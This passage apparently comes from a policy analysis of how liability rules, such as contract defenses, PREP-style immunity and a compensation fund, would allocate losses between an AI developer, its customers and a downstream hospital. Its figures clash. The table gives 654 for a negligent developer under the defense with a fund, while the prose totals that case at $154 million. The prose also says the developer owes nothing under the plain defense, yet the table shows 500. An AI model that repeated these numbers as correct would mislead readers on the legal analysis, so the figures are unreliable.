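| Developer | No clause | Defense | PREP-style immunity | Defense with fund |
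|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 500 | 500 | 0 to 500 | 500 |
| Negligent | 650 | 500 | 0 to 500 | 654 |

The $650 million figure applies only if customers can prove negligence and no contract term blocks their claims. With standard terms like Anthropic's, a negligent developer might pay only $500 million under existing law, unless a court found its conduct bad enough to set the terms aside. The immunity has a range because the meaning of "loss" is uncertain. The developer would pay nothing if the word covered every claim in the example, and the full $500 million if it excluded refunds and debts.

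Under the defense with a fund, a negligent developer would repay the fund's $84 million and owe its customers the $70 million that the fund had not covered, for a total of $154 million. It would owe nothing under the plain defense or the immunity. The hospital would still be short $1.04 million, because it has no contract with the developer. Congress could let the hospital sue a negligent developer for the remainder, but it would then have to decide how many other businesses further down the chain could do the same.
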